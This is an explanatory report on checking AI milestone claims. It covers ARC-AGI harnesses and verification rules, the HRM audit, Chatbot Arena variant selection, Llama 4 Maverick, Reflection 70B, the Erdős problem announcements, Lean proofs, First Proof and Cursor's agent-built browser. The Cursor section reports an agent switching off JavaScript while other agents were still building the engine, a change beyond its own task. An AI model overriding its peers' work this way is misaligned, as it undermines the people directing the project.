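ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same minimal conditions. It believes that a future artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a human, should be able to solve the games under these conditions. That is a reasonable requirement for such a system, but it does not make for a fully neutral comparison of today's products, because the same conditions can suit one company's training better than another's. OpenAI's models are trained with their earlier reasoning in view and have learned to rely on it, and the Standard harness removes it.

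Later results show that the choice of harness can change the ranking. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard harness with 81.2%, compared with 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. But ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 first with 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. A claim that one of these models is better at ARC-AGI-3 therefore means little unless it names the harness.

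Even the full score would not settle some people's claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize considers Astra a major advance but does not make that claim, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of the real world.

### ARC Prize's verification rules

ARC Prize has tested models on hidden tasks from the start, and in November 2025 it turned its procedure into a formal programme. Under its testing policy, only a score from the hidden tasks counts as verified, and companies must agree not to keep the tasks sent to their models. The testing code is public, and for ARC-AGI-3 anyone can replay a model's moves. ARC Prize reports a single run instead of an average and states which harness it used. It publishes results within 30 days of a model's release or, if the model is already on sale, within 30 days of the end of testing.

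Smaller teams have to publish their whole system, which must run in under 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000. Their public and hidden scores also have to be within 10 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-1 and within 3 on ARC-AGI-2. A much higher public score would suggest that the developers had tuned the system to puzzles they could see.

ARC Prize receives money from some of the companies it tests, and it announced donations from five AI laboratories when its verification programme began. Its policy bars donors from seeing hidden tasks or influencing testing, and requires staff with a personal interest in a company to stay out of decisions about it. A panel of academics reviews the method but not each result. These safeguards are considerably stronger than the original FrontierMath arrangement, in which a company under test owned the questions, but ARC Prize is still not financially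 independent of the industry.

The policy caps each run at $10,000, but all 12 Astra runs cost more, and the most expensive cost almost $50,000. The policy also describes the public ARC-AGI-3 games as harder than the semi-private ones, while the benchmark's paper describes them as easier. Sol's official results, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the leaderboard, fit the paper's description better. A tester who expects a higher score on the semi-private games may mistake an ordinary drop for overfitting to the public ones.

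### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A score can also hold up fairly well even when the explanation for it is wrong. In June 2025, the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence published a small network that it said was inspired by how the brain works at several speeds. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that the network solved 40.3% of ARC-AGI-1 with only 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples. Social media posts about it drew more than four million views.

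The model (HRM for short) has a slow "high-level" module that plans and a fast "low-level" module that takes several steps for each step of the planner. An outer loop feeds the result back in so that the model can improve its answer, and a learned signal determines when to stop. For each puzzle, the system solves 1,000 altered versions, for example with the grid rotated or the colours swapped. It then reverses the changes and submits the two most common answers, since ARC-AGI-1 allows two attempts.

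HRM scored 32% when ARC Prize ran it on 100 hidden puzzles, compared with the 41% originally claimed, according to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The run took just over nine hours and cost $148.50. The nine-point drop is not alarming, because the hidden puzzles are somewhat harder and a score near 40% on 100 puzzles can easily vary by five points through chance. ARC Prize judged that a badly overfitted model would have fallen to around 10% or less. HRM scored 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

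One of the paper's comparisons does not hold with the lower score. Wang and colleagues wrote that HRM substantially surpassed much larger models, including OpenAI's o3-mini-high at 34.5%. They took that figure from the official leaderboard, which uses the hidden puzzles, while HRM's 40.3% came from the public ones. On the hidden puzzles HRM scored 32%, slightly below o3-mini-high, but the difference is too small to rank the two.

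ARC Prize then ran ablations to find out which parts of HRM mattered. It first replaced the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer, the standard type of network behind language models, keeping the number of parameters and everything else the same. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five points of HRM, and HRM's extra computation may explain some of that gap.

The outer loop made a much bigger difference. Adding a single round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and using eight passes instead of one doubled it. Most of the benefit came from refinement during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained without refinement, even when both had only one pass to answer.

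Sapient's paper had made a similar comparison and reached the opposite conclusion, reporting that HRM scored more than twice as high as a transformer with the same training setup. But by the paper's own description, HRM added both the two-speed design and the mechanism that controls the outer loop, so the comparison can't show which of them produced the gain. When ARC Prize kept the loop in both systems, most of the advantage disappeared.

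HRM's score also overstates how much it learned about puzzles in general. Its training data included the worked examples from the 400 puzzles used to evaluate it, along with 560 other puzzles. When ARC Prize removed the other 560 from the training data, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. The model never saw the answers it had to produce, so this wasn't cheating. But at test time HRM receives only a grid and a label that identifies the puzzle, so it needs to have learned what the label stands for during training. It can't attempt a new puzzle without more training, whereas a language model can read the examples and try straight away.

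The audit was possible because Sapient had published its code and answered questions. ARC Prize then published its modified version. The refinement loop, which the ablations had picked out, also proved useful in other models. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls refinement loops the defining theme of that year's competition and describes competitive networks with only 7 million parameters. Faisal reports that by December 2026, a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

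## Reporting the best result, or testing a model that was not released

If a developer tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score, that score will usually be too high, even if every test was fair. The score may also come from a version that is never released to the public, as happened with o3. Both problems arose in 2025 on Chatbot Arena, then the most influential ranking of language models.

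### How votes become ratings

Researchers from several universities launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Simply counting wins would favour models that had met weak opponents. The site's organisers, LMArena, therefore use a method called the Bradley–Terry model, which Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, describe in detail. It gives each model i a rating Rᵢ such that

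P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ) / 400))

A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their contests. A computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models can be compared even if they never competed directly. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, A should beat C 76% of the time.

Every rating has some error because it comes from a limited number of votes. Against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 347 / √n points, where n is the number of votes. After 3,000 votes it is 6.3 points.

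### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a company submits 27 equally good variants. Each rating has a 2.5% chance of being at least 1.96 standard errors too high, so the chance that at least one of the 27 is that high is 1 − 0.975²⁷, or about 50%. On average, the highest of the 27 ratings is 2.0 standard errors above the true value. With 3,000 votes per variant, the standard error is 6.3 points, so the company can expect to gain 2.0 × 6.3, or about 13 points, from luck alone.

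| Equally good variants | Expected gain, 1,000 votes each | Expected gain, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

These figures assume that the errors follow a bell curve and are independent, so that one variant's error doesn't help predict another's. If the errors are partly shared, for example because all the variants faced the same misrated opponent, the gain is smaller. A correlation of 0.5 between them would reduce the 13 points to 9. Singh and colleagues use a simpler formula, √(2 ln N) standard errors for N variants, which overestimates the gain when N is this small and would give 16 points for 27 variants.

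Thirteen points is a small difference in quality, since a model with that lead should win only 52% of the time. But it can move a model up several places where scores are close together.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for public download on 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" (Elo is the chess rating system that the site originally used). That score put Meta in second place. The tested version was different from the one people could download. A footnote to a chart said that the tested version had been optimised for conversation.

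Interconnects' *Llama 4* reports that users noticed the tested and released models behaved differently before most of them noticed the wording that distinguished the two. It called the results "fake", which goes too far, because the votes were real and Meta had named the version it tested. But few readers would have understood from the word "experimental" that they couldn't get the model that earned the score.

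LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder reported that the experimental model's answers in them were longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it came 32nd. Picking a lucky variant can't plausibly explain a fall of 30 places, so voters must have liked the experimental model much more than the downloadable one.

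LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters, and LMArena promised to update its own rules (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta replied that it experiments with many custom versions and was curious to see what developers would do with the open version. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules had not specifically forbidden customised models.

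Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. His testimony concerns what people at Meta intended, which re-testing the model could not have shown.

### The hidden variants

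Singh and colleagues published their study later that April. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models are ranked on the leaderboard, and they began the study because they thought the site was showing one of Cohere's models too rarely. They combined records of about 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 providers.

Those records left out unreleased models, which appear on the site under code names. To find them, the team ran a script that visited the site between January and March 2025, collected 5,864 contests and prompted the models to identify themselves. (The site discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so the script did not distort the ratings.) Based on their answers, 27 of the code-named models were Meta's and ten were Google's. Another 16 from Meta were on a separate leaderboard for models that read images.

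A model can be wrong about who made it, and two of the 27 identifications rest on a single answer each, but 14 rest on more than 20 each. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed nearly everything except the count, starting with the charge of favouritism. LMArena wrote that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that the site's policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also said that large companies tested more because they built more, and that Cohere itself had tested nine since January.

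The same reply promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants. This suggests the old policy had not made it clear, and smaller developers may not have known they could do this. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories.

### How much the testing helped

The study's first simulation suggested that private testing could add about 100 points. LMArena objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that this number came from an arbitrary choice of how widely the variants' scores were spread. LMArena's own simulation, based on real Arena data, gave a gain of 11 points from 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 points in the table above. Singh and colleagues revised their simulation, which now gives about 50 points from 20 variants that differ in quality.

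The two sides were partly measuring different things. Singh and colleagues count the whole gain from picking the best variant as bias, while LMArena counts only the part due to luck, arguing that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. For example, if the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and each measurement has a standard error of 6.3, the observed ratings have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or 21 points. The variant with the highest observed rating should then score about 42 points above the average variant. Of those 42 points, 38 reflect voters' real preference for that model and 4 are luck.

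The 38 points are evidence of what Arena's voters like, and LMArena is right that they are not a measurement error. But what voters like may not be what other users need, and a competitor that submits only one model cannot gain those points. Maverick shows how much a model tuned to voters' taste can differ from the one a company releases.

LMArena also argued that any gain from luck disappears as new votes arrive. If a winning variant has 3,000 votes from private testing and gets another 3,000 after release, combining them halves the 13-point gain. This correction works only if the model stays the same and the site keeps testing it. It also comes too late for the announcement, because at the time LMArena could publish a rating after 2,000 votes, all of which could come from private testing.

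Singh and colleagues tested the effect by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. They do, and if these are the usual 95% margins, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. The 17-point gap is therefore ordinary noise, but a company benefits from that noise when it keeps only the higher score. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, a gap of just over two standard errors, which was probably a real difference.

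Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, found LMArena's first public reply disappointing. LMArena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, but did not address the company's ability to choose which model to release after seeing all the scores. Willison wanted a footnote for each top model giving the number of variants tested and the other variants' scores.

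### Who got the data

Companies also learn from the contests, since they can see the prompts sent to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. LMArena countered that open models made up 40.9%. Most of the gap comes from different definitions of "open". Singh and colleagues counted models with downloadable weights but restrictive licences, such as Llama, as a separate group, with 29.7% of the data. Together, the two groups received 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

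The study's comparison of how often models appeared is weaker. On their busiest days, one OpenAI model and one Google model each took part in 34% of the contests the script recorded, against 3.3% for the busiest model from Reka, a startup. Each figure is the highest for any of a company's models on any day, so it is inflated by the same best-of-many selection that the study criticises. Google had about two dozen models on the site and Reka had one. OpenAI's 34% came from only 100 contests, recorded the day after GPT-4.5 came out. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

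To find out whether Arena data helps, the team trained three versions of a small Cohere model with different amounts of it. They measured how often each version beat Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% when it made up 30% of the training mix, and 49.9% when it made up 70%. Scores on MMLU, an academic multiple-choice test, did not improve.

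The paper's abstract reports the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a 112% gain. LMArena answered that ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by a machine judge, not by human votes, so the result can't show with certainty how Arena ratings would change. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings match Arena's closely, with a correlation of 98.6%. But that correlation may not hold for models trained specifically to do well on such prompts, because it was not measured on them. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data improves a model's performance on Arena-style prompts, but much weaker evidence of how many points it would add to the model's Arena rating.

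LMArena largely conceded one complaint and agreed to mark retired models clearly. The study had found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although the site listed only 47 as retired.

### The rules in 2026

The site, now called Arena, still lets companies test several unreleased variants and sends them the results privately. It has not adopted the study's main recommendation, to publish every variant's score permanently, and its rules don't require the footnote Willison asked for.

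Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, the score of a model tested before release stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after release. This removes most of the effect of luck, but a company can still gain an advantage by choosing among variants that really differ. To list a score on the leaderboard before a model is generally available, a company must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ, a rule that was not in place for Maverick.

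The April policy also let companies choose their public models' system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer includes that permission.

### Reflection 70B

In September 2024, outsiders could not establish which model had earned the scores reported for Reflection 70B, whereas this was known for Maverick. Matt Shumer, head of the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model". It was a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters, trained to check its first answer and correct it before replying. According to Davison's *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*, Shumer said that it beat GPT-4o on every benchmark tested.

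Within two days, Artificial Analysis ran the downloadable model on MMLU. It scored the same as the older Llama 3 70B and well below Llama 3.1 70B, the model it was supposed to improve on. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave the firm access to a private service running what he said was the correct model. The private service scored better, though still below the claims. VentureBeat (2024) quoted the firm as saying it could not verify "exactly what we were testing". HyperWrite uploaded new files, but these did significantly worse than the private service, according to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024).

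Users began to suspect that the service was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its replies sometimes identified it as Claude and at other times skipped the word "Claude". It also seemed to split text into tokens the way another company's model would, which is a useful clue because each family of models splits text differently. In *Report*, a Hugging Face discussion opened by gileneo, one user called this clear proof, while another blamed a broken connection at OpenRouter, which relays requests to models.

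Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied the training data and run the service, published an account about a month after the launch. He had found a bug in the code that scored the answers, and released the model, the data and the code so that others could repeat the tests. VentureBeat listed both sets of scores:

| Benchmark | Claimed in September | Chaudhary's rerun |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.9% | 90.94% |
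| GPQA | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval | 91% | 89.02% |
| MATH | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| IFEval | 90.13% | 87.63% |

The 99.2% score on GSM8K should have raised suspicion from the start. Some of that test's questions are faulty, so a model that got the arithmetic right would probably score lower. The bug had inflated this score and the one on MATH.

Chaudhary denied that the service had ever used Claude, and said that Shumer had no access to its code or servers. Shumer conceded that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported". The only explanation either statement gives for the low MMLU score that Artificial Analysis measured on the first public files is the claim of a bad upload. The rerun came a month later, so it can't show which model was answering in September. One sceptic on Reddit pointed out that a month was long enough to train a new model that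 would reproduce the odd behaviour. There is no evidence that anyone did, but a hosted service returns only text, so without technical proof of the model's identity, users have to trust the operator about which model produced it.

Such large gaps appear to be unusual. Epoch AI ran models released between 2023 and 2025 on GPQA, a difficult science test, and compared the results with the developers' scores. Most matched closely, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation was rare. That is reassuring about tests with a fixed answer key and models that outsiders can run, but it does not cover ratings based on votes or variants that a company never released.

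## Whether the result was new: solved problems and software built from scratch

Some milestone claims don't come with a score. When a company announces that its AI has proved a theorem or written a large program, outsiders have to check whether the result is correct, whether it is new, and how much of it was the AI's work. These need separate checks because a proof may be correct but decades old, or correct and new but dependent on an idea that a person typed into the prompt.

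### Ten "previously unsolved" problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems scattered through his papers and letters. In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. On the site, "open" means only that Bloom has not seen a paper that solves the problem.

In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University thought Erdős problem 339 looked too easy to still be open and asked ChatGPT, which pointed to a published solution. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* that Sawhney then teamed up with Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and they used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

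eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) traces the series of posts in which OpenAI's staff described this work. On 12 October Sébastien Bubeck wrote that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" (his quotation marks) problem 339 by realising that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. Sellke then wrote of ten problems that were "listed as open", which was true of the website. Finally Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Weil thus called the problems unsolved, when Bloom's website had only listed them as open. The word "found" was also ambiguous, because it can mean either working out a solution or looking one up.

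Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", since GPT-5 had only found papers that he didn't know about. Weil deleted the post. The Decoder reported that most of the other posts also disappeared and that the researchers admitted their mistake. It pointed out that Bubeck had used the phrase "found solutions" despite knowing what GPT-5 had contributed. But Bubeck had publicly described the first result accurately days earlier, so carelessness is a likelier explanation than intent to mislead.

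Nobody disputed the mathematics, and the claim was wrong only because the solutions were not new. The search was still useful, because GPT-5 had found papers that the list's maintainer had missed. Google's Gemini later did something similar with problem 1089, which an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already settled.

### The problems that AI did solve

Two months later, two amateurs made the same mistake. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* tells the story of Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left college without a degree. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted an AI-written proof for problem 333 and said that, to the best of their knowledge, no AI had solved an open Erdős problem by itself before. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had published an answer in 1977. By 4 January 2026, the two had a solution to problem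 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and nobody could find an earlier one.

No search can prove that a proof is new, because a forgotten paper may still turn up. The claim gets stronger only as more people who know the field look for an earlier proof and find none. In January, a team led by Google DeepMind ran Gemini on 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. The team reported four new solutions and nine old ones that people had forgotten. Without a literature search, it might have announced all 13 as new.

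Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public page that records what AI contributed to each problem. By February, Howlett writes, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October. Most of this help was literature search. In many other cases a model had combined known theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician. In at least two cases, a model had found an original proof of a previously unsolved problem with little human input. The number of problems AI solved could fairly be given as about 100 or as two, depending on what counts as solving one. The solutions AI found without help tended to be short and to follow standard techniques.

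In May a second DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars each. Together, the two DeepMind teams had reported 13 new solutions, more than the ten that Weil had wrongly claimed for GPT-5.

On 20 May OpenAI announced a much more important result. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. An unreleased OpenAI model used methods from a distant branch of mathematics to find arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows. OpenAI published the proof together with a paper in which nine leading mathematicians assessed it. Tim Gowers, one of the nine, said he would have recommended the proof to one of the field's top journals "without any hesitation".

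OpenAI had learned from October, and this time experts examined the proof before the announcement. They could judge whether it was correct and whether the idea was new, but they had less information about how the model had found the proof. Epoch AI complains that the most impressive results have come from inside AI companies that disclose few details of their experiments, such as how many problems they tried.

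### What a computer-checked proof establishes

As AI-written proofs multiply, the people who can check them have too little time to do so. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people post 100- to 200-page papers that no human has read or ever will, with proofs that an AI both wrote and checked.

One remedy is Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A proof in Lean begins with a formal statement, for instance:

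theorem even_square (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (n * n)

This statement means that if a natural number n is even, then n × n is even. The proof comes next, and Lean breaks it into very small steps. A short program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms of mathematics or from theorems it has already checked. The check doesn't depend on how persuasive the argument sounds or whether a person or an AI wrote it. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is true, unless the kernel has a bug.

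People still have to do some of the checking, starting with loopholes. Authors can use Lean's keyword "sorry" to fill a gap in a proof and come back to it later, and they can also add their own axioms. Lean can list everything a finished proof assumes, so a reader can rule out both loopholes in a minute.

It is harder to make sure that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Lean's natural numbers include no negative ones, for example, so 2 − 3 comes out as 0, and a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning. Or if mathematicians take it for granted that a conjecture about every number excludes zero, but the formal version doesn't say so, an AI can "disprove" the conjecture with zero, and the kernel will accept the proof. Erdős also sometimes stated problems ambiguously, so Bloom had to choose the most sensible reading.

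Lean also can't check whether a result was already known. Its kernel would have accepted a formal proof for problem 333 just as it would one for problem 728.

Epoch AI built a benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, to cover all of this at once. It has 68 problems from Bloom's list that were open in August 2026, each stated in Lean. Each AI system normally gets a budget of $300 per problem, and the code that runs the test is public. By late October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI (2026). None of the tested models had a published knowledge cutoff later than June, so they could not have learned these solutions in training. For solutions from its own runs, Epoch links to the Lean proof and the full record of the model's attempt, where it has published them. A model may find a proof but fail to translate it into Lean, so the benchmark probably understates what models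 can do.

### Navier–Stokes: a proved result with disputed credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours.

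The official wording of the problem allows such a force, so OpenAI had proved what the prize asks for. A flow that blows up with no force is a stronger result, because zero is itself a smooth force. According to Tao's blog, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof of this stronger result on 20 November, with heavy assistance from AI, and also provided it in a form that a computer can check.

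Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, who is at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, and the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

A literature search is useless here, because nobody claims that the method had been published. Checking the proof in Lean doesn't help either, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it first. Dated drafts and messages could show when Buckmaster and Alpöge had the idea. Finding out whether it reached OpenAI's agents would require the company's training data, instructions and logs, which outsiders can't inspect. Both sides also have a stake in the answer, because Alpöge works for OpenAI's main competitor.

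### First Proof: unpublished questions with locked answers

Novelty is easier to establish before a test than to argue about afterwards. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians applied this principle in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), which set AI systems ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had proved the answers but not published them. They put the encrypted proofs online and unlocked them a week later, on 13 February. Until then no model could look up the proofs, and afterwards anyone could confirm that the organisers had had the answers all along.

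One of First Proof's answers had partly leaked. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medal winner, had forgotten that an old version of his website contained a partial proof for his question, and the Internet Archive had kept a copy. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay from August, describes First Proof's solutions as having "never been posted anywhere online". That was the intention, but it is hard to guarantee.

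Many purported proofs arrived within days. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto looked at many of them and thought most were bogus. The two best-known entries came from OpenAI and DeepMind. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an unreleased model on all ten questions. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, five of that model's proofs appeared to be correct, as did six from DeepMind's system Aletheia, though experts disagreed about one of the six. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI had been confident of another proof, which experts then found to be wrong. These assessments were unofficial because the organisers did not grade any entries.

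The rules barred people from helping with the mathematics. The Stack reported that OpenAI's researchers had prompted the model along the way and kept no clear transcripts. OpenAI later said that it had a technique for getting similar results without human intervention, but it had tried this on only one of the proofs. Its five correct answers are therefore good evidence of what its model and researchers could do together in a week, but weaker evidence of what the model could do alone.

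Solving a First Proof question also differs from solving an open problem, because everybody knows that an answer exists. Knowing this may affect how well a model does. Barreto and Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make the problem sound easier.

According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers of First Proof found some first-round solutions nearly impossible to vet and could not always tell how much the AI had done itself. For the second round, they ran the systems themselves and had specialists grade the proofs. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) lists four entrants: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from university teams. Scientific American reported in June that the best system got six or seven of the ten questions basically right (*AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*).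 Nature called the round the first test to use research-level questions, keep them out of the training data and have mathematicians formally grade the answers.

The second round provides better evidence on all three questions than any company's announcement, but only for systems that the organisers could run. For example, the test did not include the model behind OpenAI's unit-distance proof, which came three weeks before the results.

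### Cursor's browser

Software raises the same questions as a proof, but anyone with the code can try it. On 14 January 2026 Cursor, a startup that makes AI coding tools, described a swarm of agents that had spent almost a week "building a web browser from scratch". Lin's account for the company, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reported over a million lines of code and linked to a public repository. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Some planned and divided up the work, while others each took one task and coded it.

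Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, went further on X, writing that the browser "kind of works" and that its rendering engine, the part that turns a web page's code into a picture, was "from-scratch". He listed the parts, including a custom engine for JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive. The post drew more than 6 million views, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

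Two days after the announcement, a programmer who goes by embedding-shapes tried to compile the code into a program that runs, but the attempt failed with 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that none of the latest 100 versions in the repository compiled cleanly either. The post proposed that anything claimed to be a browser should at least compile and display a simple page. It also conceded that Cursor's article never says the browser works.

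Cursor soon repaired the code and added instructions. The programmer Simon Willison followed them and got a working browser window. His post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, which has the same title as Cursor's, shows Google's home page looking mostly right except for a huge plus sign near the search button.

The failed builds therefore showed that the version Cursor had published did not work, but an earlier version might have worked. At their peak the agents saved about 1,000 changes an hour, so 100 versions could cover as little as six minutes of work. Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, explained that the system deliberately let agents leave small errors for others to fix. When it required every change to be perfect, many agents worked on the same small mistake and everything slowed down. Allowing small errors kept the error rate low and steady. In *Towards self-driving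 codebases*, Lin accepts that this method needs a final clean-up before release. Cursor, not the agents, was at fault for announcing the browser without one.

### Which parts were from scratch

Programs list the outside libraries they use, so readers could check the words "from scratch" without running anything. On the forum Hacker News, nindalf found several components of Servo, a browser engine that Mozilla started, and concluded that Cursor's browser was Servo "with extra steps". Lin answered in the same discussion that much of the code was new, and later went through the libraries in an interview with Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (FastRender is the browser's name). Their accounts fit together fairly well:

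| Part that Truell listed | Existing code it used | New code, according to Lin |
|---|---|---|
| HTML parsing | Servo's parser | The page structure built from the parsed text |
| CSS cascade (which style applies where) | Servo's CSS parser | The cascade itself |
| Layout | Taffy, for two modern layout methods | Three older layout methods |
| Text shaping | HarfBuzz | The surrounding text system |
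| Painting | Skia | The surrounding paint system |
| JavaScript engine | QuickJS, and a parser Lin had written earlier | An engine still in development |

Truell's "from-scratch" claim was clearly wrong about HTML parsing and only partly right about most of the rest. The JavaScript engine existed but didn't run, because one agent had switched JavaScript off while others were still working on the engine. Another agent had added QuickJS as a stopgap until the engine was ready.

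But the claim that the browser was just Servo was also exaggerated. Taffy's developer confirmed that the browser used Taffy, but thought the code for older layout methods was custom, similar to Servo's but not the same. Willison took the obvious display errors as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing engine. Gregory Terzian, who works on Servo, agreed that they had not copied one, but considered the design much worse than a copy. Posting as polyglotfacto, Terzian cited a central loop based on a misreading of the web standard it is supposed to follow.

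Lin blamed the borrowed libraries on an oversight in the instructions, which called for a browser built from scratch but didn't specify which libraries the agents had to avoid. The instructions for a later run did. This is a fair account of how the libraries got in, but it doesn't explain why the announcement still said "from scratch" when Cursor could have read the list of libraries the browser used.

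### How much the agents did alone

The most novel part of Cursor's claim was the week without human help, and outsiders had the least evidence to check that part. Lin says that nobody could steer a run once it had started. But the team rewrote the instructions between runs as it learned what went wrong, and Lin attributes only "the vast majority" of the changes to the system. People therefore shaped the project even if nobody intervened during the final week. Cursor recorded every agent's messages and actions with timestamps, and outsiders would need those records to tell whether people helped only between runs or also during that week.

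The number of lines is a poor measure of what the agents achieved. Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, told The Register (*Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*) that Servo and another independent browser, Ladybird, do much more with about a million lines each. He was still impressed that the agents could manage so much code at all, however poorly. In *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), Software Improvement Group counted over 3 million lines and rated them 1.3 out of 5 for ease of maintenance, among the worst 5% of the systems it sees. The firm used its own product for this and did not test how well the browser displays pages. It estimated that changes to the code would take about four times as long as in a well-built system.

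The best comparison came from embedding-shapes, the critic who had found the build errors, who directed a single AI agent to write another browser over three days in January. Both browsers are written in Rust. According to Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, the new one has 20,000 lines, uses no outside Rust libraries and relies on the operating system only for images and text. Willison installed it and called the result "really impressive". So AI could write a simple browser nearly from scratch without thousands of agents or a million lines of code. This browser doesn't support Cursor's claim about autonomy, however, because a person directed the agent throughout.

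## When the outside check is itself disputed

Critics of an announcement can make mistakes too, by running the wrong experiment or by claiming more than their results support. This happened in disputes over Google's chip layouts and over Apple's tests of reasoning models.

### The chip-layout claim

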